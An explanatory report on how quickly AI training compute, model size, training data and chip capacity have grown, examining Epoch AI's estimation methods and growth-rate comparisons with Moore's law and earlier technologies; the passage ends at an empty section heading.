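# Growth in AI Model Size, Training Compute and Deployment, Compared with Earlier Technologies

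## What is being measured and how growth rates are compared

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since about 2010, developers have trained these models with rapidly growing amounts of computation. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, has also gained users quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many writers conclude that AI is outpacing every earlier technology, including electricity, computers and the internet.

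That conclusion combines three claims: that the computation, data and money going into AI are growing faster than the inputs to earlier technologies did, that AI systems are improving faster than earlier machines did, and that people and firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier inventions. Published comparisons usually concern only one of these. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, "faster than the personal computer or the internet", which is a claim about adoption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* has likened a chart of AI abilities to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

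Any of the three can be true without the others. The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, more than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. (A notable model is one that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, was widely used or mattered historically.) Yet Lynch puts the share of Americans who use generative AI at 28.3%, 24th in the world and far behind Singapore's 61%. Abilities can also rise without a matching rise in inputs. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several tests as Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times its size, because its makers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. Use can also spread after abilities stop improving. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures, in one of which the best systems stay at the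 same level while firms continue to adopt existing ones.

### Who produces the figures

Three organisations supply most of the numbers in this debate. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has tracked the field since 2017 in a yearly report, the AI Index. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs OECD.AI, an online observatory that offers governments data and policy papers. The OECD also published the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues as a working paper. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, has a database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950.

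Stanford and the OECD both rely on Epoch for trends in models. Stanford's AI Index takes its list of notable models from Epoch's database, and Hobbs and colleagues, in their OECD paper, take their growth rates for parameters, data and compute from it. (The OECD lists other sources for the live charts on OECD.AI, including LinkedIn and GitHub, with compute data from a firm called Oxford Innovation.) So when a Stanford report and an OECD paper agree on how fast training compute is growing, both figures come from the same measurement. Official statistics offer little to check it against. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had sufficient data even on its own AI computing capacity.

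### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the model's output. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares them to knobs. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon built Theseus, a mechanical mouse that could find its way through a maze and had the equivalent of 40 parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion, which would take up about 700 gigabytes on a disk.

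Developers measure a language model's training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or some 225 billion words, which is roughly fifty times the length of the English Wikipedia.

AI researchers use "compute" to mean computation, and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations it takes to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate that chip makers quote. Some papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a full day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

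Inference compute is the computation a trained model needs each time someone uses it. It has become more important since 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models. Hobbs and colleagues explain that developers now let models work through a problem step by step before answering, and each step requires computation.

A simple rule connects model size, data and training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, the computer processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2N for the whole model. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter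 to reduce the error. It does one calculation for the parameters and another for the intermediate values passed between layers, and each needs about as many operations as a forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's own table gives an exact parameter count of 174.6 billion:

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Our World in Data calculates that one high-end graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090, could perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations in a year at full speed. At that rate, it would need about 285 years to train GPT-3.

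The rule is a good approximation. It ignores attention, the operation by which a language model relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which OpenAI's researchers put at usually less than 10% of the total for the models in their table. Researchers also differ on which parameters belong in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the rival Chinchilla analysis included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Neither issue matters much when the models on a chart differ by factors of thousands. "Mixture of experts" models can cause a larger error because they send each token through only part of the network. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page says to count only the active parameters. Using the advertised total gives a figure that is much too high.

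Because the rule multiplies parameters by training tokens, compute grows faster than model size as long as the data also grow. If developers double both the parameters and the tokens, training compute quadruples. A headline about models "growing fivefold a year" almost certainly refers to compute, since parameter counts have grown more slowly.

The rule also leaves out compute used after training. Answering a question requires only the forward pass, so GPT-3 uses about 2 × 175 billion operations, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, for each token it processes. Processing 900 billion tokens for users therefore takes as much compute as training the model did. A popular model may use more compute answering its users than it used in training.

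### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. For example, something that grows fivefold a year goes from 1 to 5 to 25 to 125. On an ordinary chart, the early years of such a series look almost flat next to the last one. Researchers therefore usually use a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, such as 10. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its steepness shows the growth rate. Stanford HAI uses this scale for parameters and compute. It makes trends easy to compare but absolute amounts hard to see, because the last tenfold rise takes up no more room than the first, although it may involve a million times as much computing.

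People quote the same growth rate in several forms, and converting between them takes one line of algebra. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then after T months it has multiplied by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to four rates. The first three come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, and the last is the usual form of Moore's law. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

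| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over five years | What grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 3,100× | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | about 98× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |
| 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 | about 7× | Performance of AI chips per dollar, since 2023 |
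| 1.41× | 24 months | 0.15 | about 5.6× | Transistors on a chip under Moore's law |

(Frontier models are the few with the most training compute at the time of their release.)

The table includes a five-year column because doubling times understate the differences between growth rates. Two years is a little less than five times as long as five months, but over five years a quantity that doubles every five months grows more than five hundred times as much as one that doubles every two years. The table also shows that AI has no single growth rate. Training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law, while the performance a dollar of AI hardware buys has improved only slightly faster, so a writer can make AI look ordinary or unprecedented by choosing which row to cite.

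Percentage increases can also be mistaken for growth factors. Growth of 49% a year is a factor of 1.49, and a rise of 130% is a factor of 2.3. Lynch reports a 130% rise in global corporate investment in AI in 2025. At that rate, investment would double every ten months, but one year's increase is weak evidence of a trend. The choice of period matters just as much. Our World in Data finds that training compute doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and roughly every six months after that, so an average over the whole period would overstate growth before 2010 and understate it afterwards.

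These comparisons work well for things that can be counted, such as operations, chips, dollars and users, but abilities are harder to measure. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which estimates each AI system's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon, unlike a transistor count, is an estimate that depends on the statistical model used to produce it. When they refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

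The form of the growth can also depend on the scale. Progress is close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, but exponential on METR's scale. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether AI abilities are growing "faster than Moore's law" without first specifying the unit, and no unit is obviously the correct one.

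### Exponential curves and S-curves

Most things that grow exponentially do so only for a while. The spread of an epidemic or of a new product such as the smartphone typically follows an S-curve: growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as it nears a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which

growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current size, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use this equation to explain why the early part looks exponential. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and drops out, and what remains, k × y, is the equation for pure exponential growth. The bracket begins to bite only later. Growth in absolute terms peaks at the turning point, where y is half of L, and slows from there on.

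An exponential and an S-curve can stay close for a long time. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) draws an example S-curve with a growth rate of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100. If the S-curve and an exponential with the same growth rate both start at 1, then after 24 steps the exponential has reached 11 and the S-curve 10, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After 46 steps, at the S-curve's turning point, the exponential has reached 99 and the S-curve 50. Someone with data for only the first 24 steps, about half the time to the turning point, would have little chance of telling which curve the data followed.

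Better data do not necessarily solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, a forecaster with infinitely many perfect measurements still could not tell whether the ceiling is 1 or 5. They also cite forecasts that failed in practice, such as those for oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. Forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to place the turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's methods, explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse.

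This has already come up with AI. METR's early results suggested that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-curve to the data for 15 leading models. The curve matched the data well and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest model in the set was released. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone cannot settle which curve is right, and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. That concern is reasonable, but the work of Sandberg and colleagues suggests that such a fit would put the turning point just before the end of the data whether or not growth was really slowing. METR kept adding systems to its chart until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian, who recomputed it, still describe the increase as exponential. That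 makes a turning point in mid-2025 look unlikely, though a later one remains possible.

The share of people who use a technology cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must level off, though when and how far below 100% are uncertain. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for training compute or for abilities. A technology launched three years ago will nearly always be growing faster in percentage terms than one that most households already own, so a fair comparison sets AI's adoption today against that of the internet or the computer at a similar age or a similar share of the population.

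### General-purpose technologies

The comparison also requires choosing which earlier technologies to include. Economists distinguish general-purpose technologies (abbreviated GPTs, unrelated to OpenAI's model names), which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with the light bulb. Productivity grew faster as people adopted electric light. Once nearly everybody had it, the extra growth ended, but the gain in output per hour remained. A general-purpose technology affects growth for longer because people keep inventing things that build on it.

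The OECD study *Is generative AI a general purpose technology* reviews the early evidence and concludes that generative AI appears to have all three traits, though productivity gains may take time. If so, it should be compared with electricity and the computer rather than with a single successful product. None of the three traits concerns inputs, however, so even if training compute kept growing fivefold every year, that growth would not by itself put AI in the same class as electricity.

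## Records of AI models: training compute, parameters and training data

The Stanford and OECD trends draw on a database that Epoch AI first assembled for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 report led by Jaime Sevilla. Epoch AI has kept adding to the database, which contains 3,731 models, 1,128 of them notable, according to its *Records*. Each model has a row, with columns including its developer, release date, parameters, training data and training compute.

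Epoch's database has a parameter count for 64% of the models it lists, training compute for 38% and training time for 15%. A growth rate calculated from it therefore covers only models whose developers published the relevant number, or enough information for Epoch to work it out.

### How a model gets into the database

Epoch's staff find models in literature reviews, conference papers, company announcements and news coverage, and run an automated web search every week. A model qualifies if its existence is reliably documented, it learns from data, and someone trained it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* illustrates the last condition with two works from the 1950s. The database includes SNARC, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons, but excludes a thesis on the theory of such machines because it involved no trained model.

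A model counts as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best result of its time on a recognised test
- historical importance
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that it matters as much as the models above

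The cost condition lets a model enter the sample by using a lot of compute, and the cost threshold rises as the largest models get more expensive. Some of the growth among notable models therefore results from how they are defined, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The criteria have also changed. Epoch AI's 2024 study of compute trends required only 1,000 citations and had no cost condition, so growth rates from different years are based on slightly different samples.

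Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and poor before 2010, a period with only 215 entries. Small models are also under-represented. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper that uses the database, warns that the notable models are only some of all models and that readers should allow for this selection.

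### How Epoch estimates training compute

Sometimes the developer publishes the figure and Epoch copies it. Otherwise, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, using the 6 × N × D rule and multiplying by the number of passes if the developer went through the data more than once. For unusual designs, staff add up the operations layer by layer. Their worked example is the original Transformer, the 2017 Google design behind nearly all current language models. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the backward pass brings the total to three times that. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each:

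3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If the design or the data are secret, Epoch can start from the hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. OpenAI wrote that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that gives

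2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied the first figure. Epoch had to assume the utilisation. It also had to assume that OpenAI used a 16-bit number format, because the chip's peak speed depends on the format.

Meta published enough about its language model Llama 2-70B to estimate its training compute by both methods. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and calculating from the hardware gives 7.7 × 10²³. The estimates agree to within 10%, which suggests the methods are reliable when their inputs are known.

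As a last resort, Epoch infers compute from test scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits an S-curve of score against compute for each test, and uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model with a given score. This works only if the model learns about as efficiently as those in the comparison group. A company with better training methods would get a higher score from the same compute, so Epoch would overestimate its compute. Epoch advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, since the argument would be circular.

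None of these methods corrects for numerical precision. Epoch counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform 8-bit operations much faster. If developers move to lower-precision formats, some of the growth in FLOP comes from using faster, less precise operations.

Epoch gives each record a confidence label, which it defines as a 90% interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" records and about 30 for "Speculative" records. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It labels this estimate Speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. The interval runs from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch's estimate for any 2025 model.

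These bands are wide, but random errors largely cancel out in a trend that spans many models and a ten-thousandfold rise. An error that grows over time in one direction would not cancel. If Epoch's estimates had been accurate in 2020 and were ten times too high today, true growth since then would be about 3.3× a year rather than 5×. Epoch assumes that its estimates are unbiased, and outsiders have had few chances to check. One came in early 2025, when Anthropic said that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Epoch's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is consistent with that statement, but this is a weak test.

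### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to each model's training compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale against its release date. The slope depends heavily on which models are included. The table gives Epoch's results, mostly from the 2024 study, and doubling times calculated from them.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
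|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | 5.9 months |
| All notable models, newer data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× | 5.4 months |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with those two systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8× to 4.1× | 7.0 months |
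| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× | 3.7 months |
| Five largest language models at any time | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI's page gives two values for the growth rate in the second row, 4.4× a year in the opening sentence and 4.7× a year in the results table, which covers 428 models. People usually quote the 4.4×. Epoch may have updated only one number, and the difference is small.

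The highest rate in the table, 9.5×, mostly reflects language models catching up with the largest AI systems. In 2017 language models were small compared with the largest systems of the day, many of which played games or recognised images. They grew unusually fast until they caught up around the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about 5× a year. Extrapolating the growth rate measured from 2017 would have greatly overestimated later growth.

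Growth in compute across the frontier as a whole also slowed around 2018. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early researchers used much less computing power than they could have bought, so for some years they could scale up by using more of what was available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed purpose-built clusters of chips. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In 2024 Epoch treated both as outliers, far above other models of their time. Including them lowers the later growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3×, a change larger than the rate's stated margin of error. In the newer list both are below 10²¹ FLOP, less than Google's translation system of 2016. Epoch has evidently revised its estimates or stopped counting the compute for the games that the systems played against themselves.

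Models also vary widely around the fitted line. Release date explains 60% of the variation in the newer sample (measured on the logarithmic scale). Among the 2025 models, estimates range from about 10²² FLOP for a Google DeepMind weather model to 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, a factor of about 50,000. Some of the 428 entries also share training runs, because Epoch includes the compute of any earlier model that a developer builds on. For example, Google's PaLM is listed at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its descendants U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva are listed at about the same level. Because of this overlap, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the quoted intervals.

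Measured growth in training compute depends on whether one tracks the median model or the largest. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition in AI, reports that the compute of the median notable model rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. In Epoch's list, the record in December 2023 was 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. No 2024 model exceeded it, but Grok 4 used ten times as much in July 2025.

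Neither pattern is a good measure of the underlying pace, because the median depends on which models are in the sample. In 2023, Epoch's list still included many small models for images, biology and robotics. By 2025, it consisted mainly of language models from companies, most of them in the range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The change in the median therefore reflects the change in the sample as well as any growth in compute. Over the two years together, the median rose about 8× a year. The 1.35× figure is calculated correctly, but it is weak evidence that AI developers as a group have stopped scaling up, and the 48× figure was equally weak evidence of explosive growth.

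### Why the OECD's three growth rates do not multiply

In their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues give three growth rates for frontier models since 2010: 2.4× a year for parameters, 2.6× for training data, and more than 4× for compute. By the 6 × N × D rule, compute should grow as fast as the other two multiplied together:

2.4 × 2.6 ≈ 6.2

The gap between 6.2× and Epoch's 4.4× is too large to come from rounding. Over fifteen years it compounds to a factor of about 190.

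This could hardly happen if all three rates came from the same models. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum, log C = log 6 + log N + log D, so when straight lines are fitted to the same models and dates, the slope for C equals the sum of the slopes for N and D. So the three lines must come from different sets of models, or from quantities that do not quite fit the rule, and both are likely.

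Parameter counts are available for many more models than compute estimates are. The periods and types of model also differ. Hobbs and colleagues say all three rates are for frontier models, but "more than quadrupled" matches Epoch's series for all notable models better than its frontier series, which grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to 2024. The data figure is close to a rate others have quoted for language models alone.

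Measured growth also depends on definitions. Epoch counts all of a model's parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them on each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. As such designs spread, parameter counts rise faster than compute. Datasets can also grow without more compute if developers replace repeated passes over the same data with new data. Early image models typically went through the same pictures dozens of times, whereas Llama 2 was trained on its text only once.

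The three OECD figures may each describe their own samples reasonably well, but they cannot be combined. The figure to use for growth in training compute is therefore the direct estimate of 4× to 5×, not the product.

### Whether models are still getting bigger

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that disclosed parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while training compute has kept rising. Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs that can exceed 100 days.

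The plateau has an obvious possible cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Stanford HAI concludes that the flat line probably understates the real growth. Disclosure has fallen in other ways as well. Of 95 notable models in 2025, developers released 80 without the training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. (Missing code makes a model hard to reproduce, but Epoch can estimate its compute without it. Missing token counts and chip counts do more damage to the trend.)

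But secrecy is only part of the explanation, because compute can rise a long way without larger models. Three language models of known size illustrate this. The token counts for the last two follow from Epoch's compute estimates and the 6 × N × D rule.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
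| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | about 0.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | about 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1 took about 120 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, because it had 2.3 times as many parameters and was trained on more than 50 times as much data. It had fewer parameters than PaLM but took 15 times as much compute to train. All three were among the largest models of their time, and their developers published their parameter counts.

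Outsiders can only guess at the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token. He works backwards from prices and assumed profit margins, and he had previously guessed 650 billion, so the number could easily be wrong by a large factor. If it is roughly right, the number of parameters a leading model uses per token has grown less than threefold since GPT-3. Total parameter counts may have risen much more, since mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without adding much compute per token.

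Most plausibly, the largest models are still growing, but more slowly than the OECD's figure of 2.4× a year, and most of the recent growth in compute has come from using more training data. Public records are not enough to confirm this.

### Whether compute still grows fivefold a year

The fivefold growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard covers the whole period since 2020. In a summary of its findings from about September, Epoch AI names Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

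A later estimate comes from the *New York Times*, whose figures are relayed in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). The newspaper put GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10²⁷. It compared this with 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018, a rise of about 50 million times in eight years. That is more than 9× a year, but starting from GPT-1 makes growth look faster because it was a small experiment, and other systems of its day used hundreds of times as much compute.

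GPT-3 is a fairer starting point because it was the largest model of its time. In 2024 Epoch checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the largest models that followed. The table repeats that check and extends it to 2026. Figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Date | Estimate | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
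| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 37 | 117 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | just under 100 | 190 | 780 |

Up to Grok 4, the largest models stayed between the two predictions, slightly closer to 4×. GPT-6 Astra is below both. More than a year after Grok 4, the record has only doubled.

This is consistent with Epoch's 5× because the two measure different things. GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch's list, so starting from it makes later growth look slower. Epoch fits its line to the five largest models, and their average can keep rising while the record is unchanged, as more companies reach the record level.

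An average over several years also responds slowly to a change in the growth rate. If compute grew 5× a year for five years and then only doubled in the sixth, the six-year average would still be 4.3× a year, inside Epoch's interval of 4× to 6×. The dashboard figure is therefore good evidence of growth over the whole period since 2020, but it can't reliably show the growth rate in 2026.

However, two uncertain estimates are not enough to establish a slowdown. If the true figure for GPT-6 Astra were three times higher, it would be well above the 4× prediction. There could also be larger training runs that nobody outside the companies knows about. Epoch's list of notable models with known compute, which goes up to September 2025, has no entry for GPT-5 or for any Gemini model after February 2024, and it has the most gaps for the companies most likely to hold the record.

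A statement by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that outsiders can also guess too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, charts how well successive Claude models predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The LessWrong user backslashN adds that this includes the reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. He notes that the company said "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

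Some of the strongest models of 2026 needed less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch attributes to Grok 4, a 2025 model. A company can lead in ability without being near the record in compute, and Epoch uses "frontier" to refer only to compute.

The records support growth in training compute of 4× to 5× a year from 2020 to mid-2025. There are too few records since then to tell whether that pace has held, but the available numbers suggest slower growth in the largest training run.

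### One database behind many reports

The 2025 AI Index reported that training compute doubles every five months, language-model datasets every eight months and electrical power about every year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). This means compute grows 5.3× a year and datasets grow 2.8×. These rates are close to the OECD's but don't independently confirm them, because both sets of figures share a source. The small differences come from the choice of sample, period and rounding.

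Stanford HAI's 2026 edition reports that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. The overview of the research chapter describes this as growth in the computing power behind notable models, but the chapter's highlights make clear that the figure covers all AI chips. It is a separate series from the 5.3× annual growth in training compute, so it does not show that this growth has slowed.

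Publications other than those from Stanford and the OECD also rely on Epoch's data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain, reproduces Epoch's chart with permission. It also describes a ten-billion-fold rise from 2010 to 2023, but this exaggerates the growth because it compares an average model of 2010 with the largest publicly reported one of 2023. That comparison implies growth of about 5.9× a year, while the same report says the average doubled every six months (4× a year). The *New York Times* figure for GPT-1 is identical to Epoch's estimate, so the newspaper probably used Epoch's database too.

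If Epoch's estimates for recent models had a systematic error, all of these publications would repeat it, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right. Epoch publishes its methods, confidence labels and notes on individual records, so anyone can redo the calculations, but an independent check requires a different kind of evidence. Counts of the chips that companies buy can show whether a claimed training run was physically possible. The companies' own disclosures would be better still, and a few have started to reappear. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it divides its compute between different uses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the chart of text-prediction scores that prompted Kaplan's in November 2026. Neither chart gives a model's parameter count or number of training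 tokens, both of which OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020.

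## Counts of chips, electricity and spending

AI companies can keep a model's training compute secret, but the hardware is harder to hide. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power draw of the largest training runs above 100 million watts. Most of the firms that sell the chips are publicly traded and report their revenue every quarter, so researchers can estimate how much computing power exists without knowing anything about the models it runs. Epoch AI also produces most of these estimates, but bases them on company accounts rather than developers' disclosures about their models.

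### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, does not regularly publish the number it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate it from Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, which was about $102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch divides this revenue among chip types using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each part by an average price. The prices are uncertain, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. For the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, Epoch assumes a price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024.

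Epoch uses different methods for the other makers. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch combines Broadcom's revenue with an estimate of what each TPU costs to make. It relies mainly on a company-disclosed figure for Amazon and on outside analysts for Huawei.

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, but a chip with faster memory can do much more useful work at the same peak. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6×.

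In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that allow a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Hopper figure was higher than Huang's and its Blackwell figure lower, so the totals differ by only about 2%. The match is slightly weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it appears, because Epoch had already used Huang's statement to set the Hopper prices in its model.

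Growth can also be measured from records of individual data centres, which Epoch AI (2025) compiles from satellite images, permits and other public documents. In August 2024 the largest known site had computing capacity equivalent to 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has since doubled about every seven months. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million. The number of data centres is a much less useful measure. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but Stanford HAI warns that such counts ignore size.

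These records make it possible to test an entry in the model database, such as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. The company's Colossus 1 site had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s from February 2025, five months before the model's release. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the site could therefore perform

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

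and would have needed about 72 days to train Grok 4. The estimate is physically plausible, though this doesn't prove that xAI used the site that way. The test is also a loose one. All the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 could together perform more than 400 times Grok 4's training compute in a year, so chip counts can expose an impossible claim but can't tell whether an estimate is three times too high.

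### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

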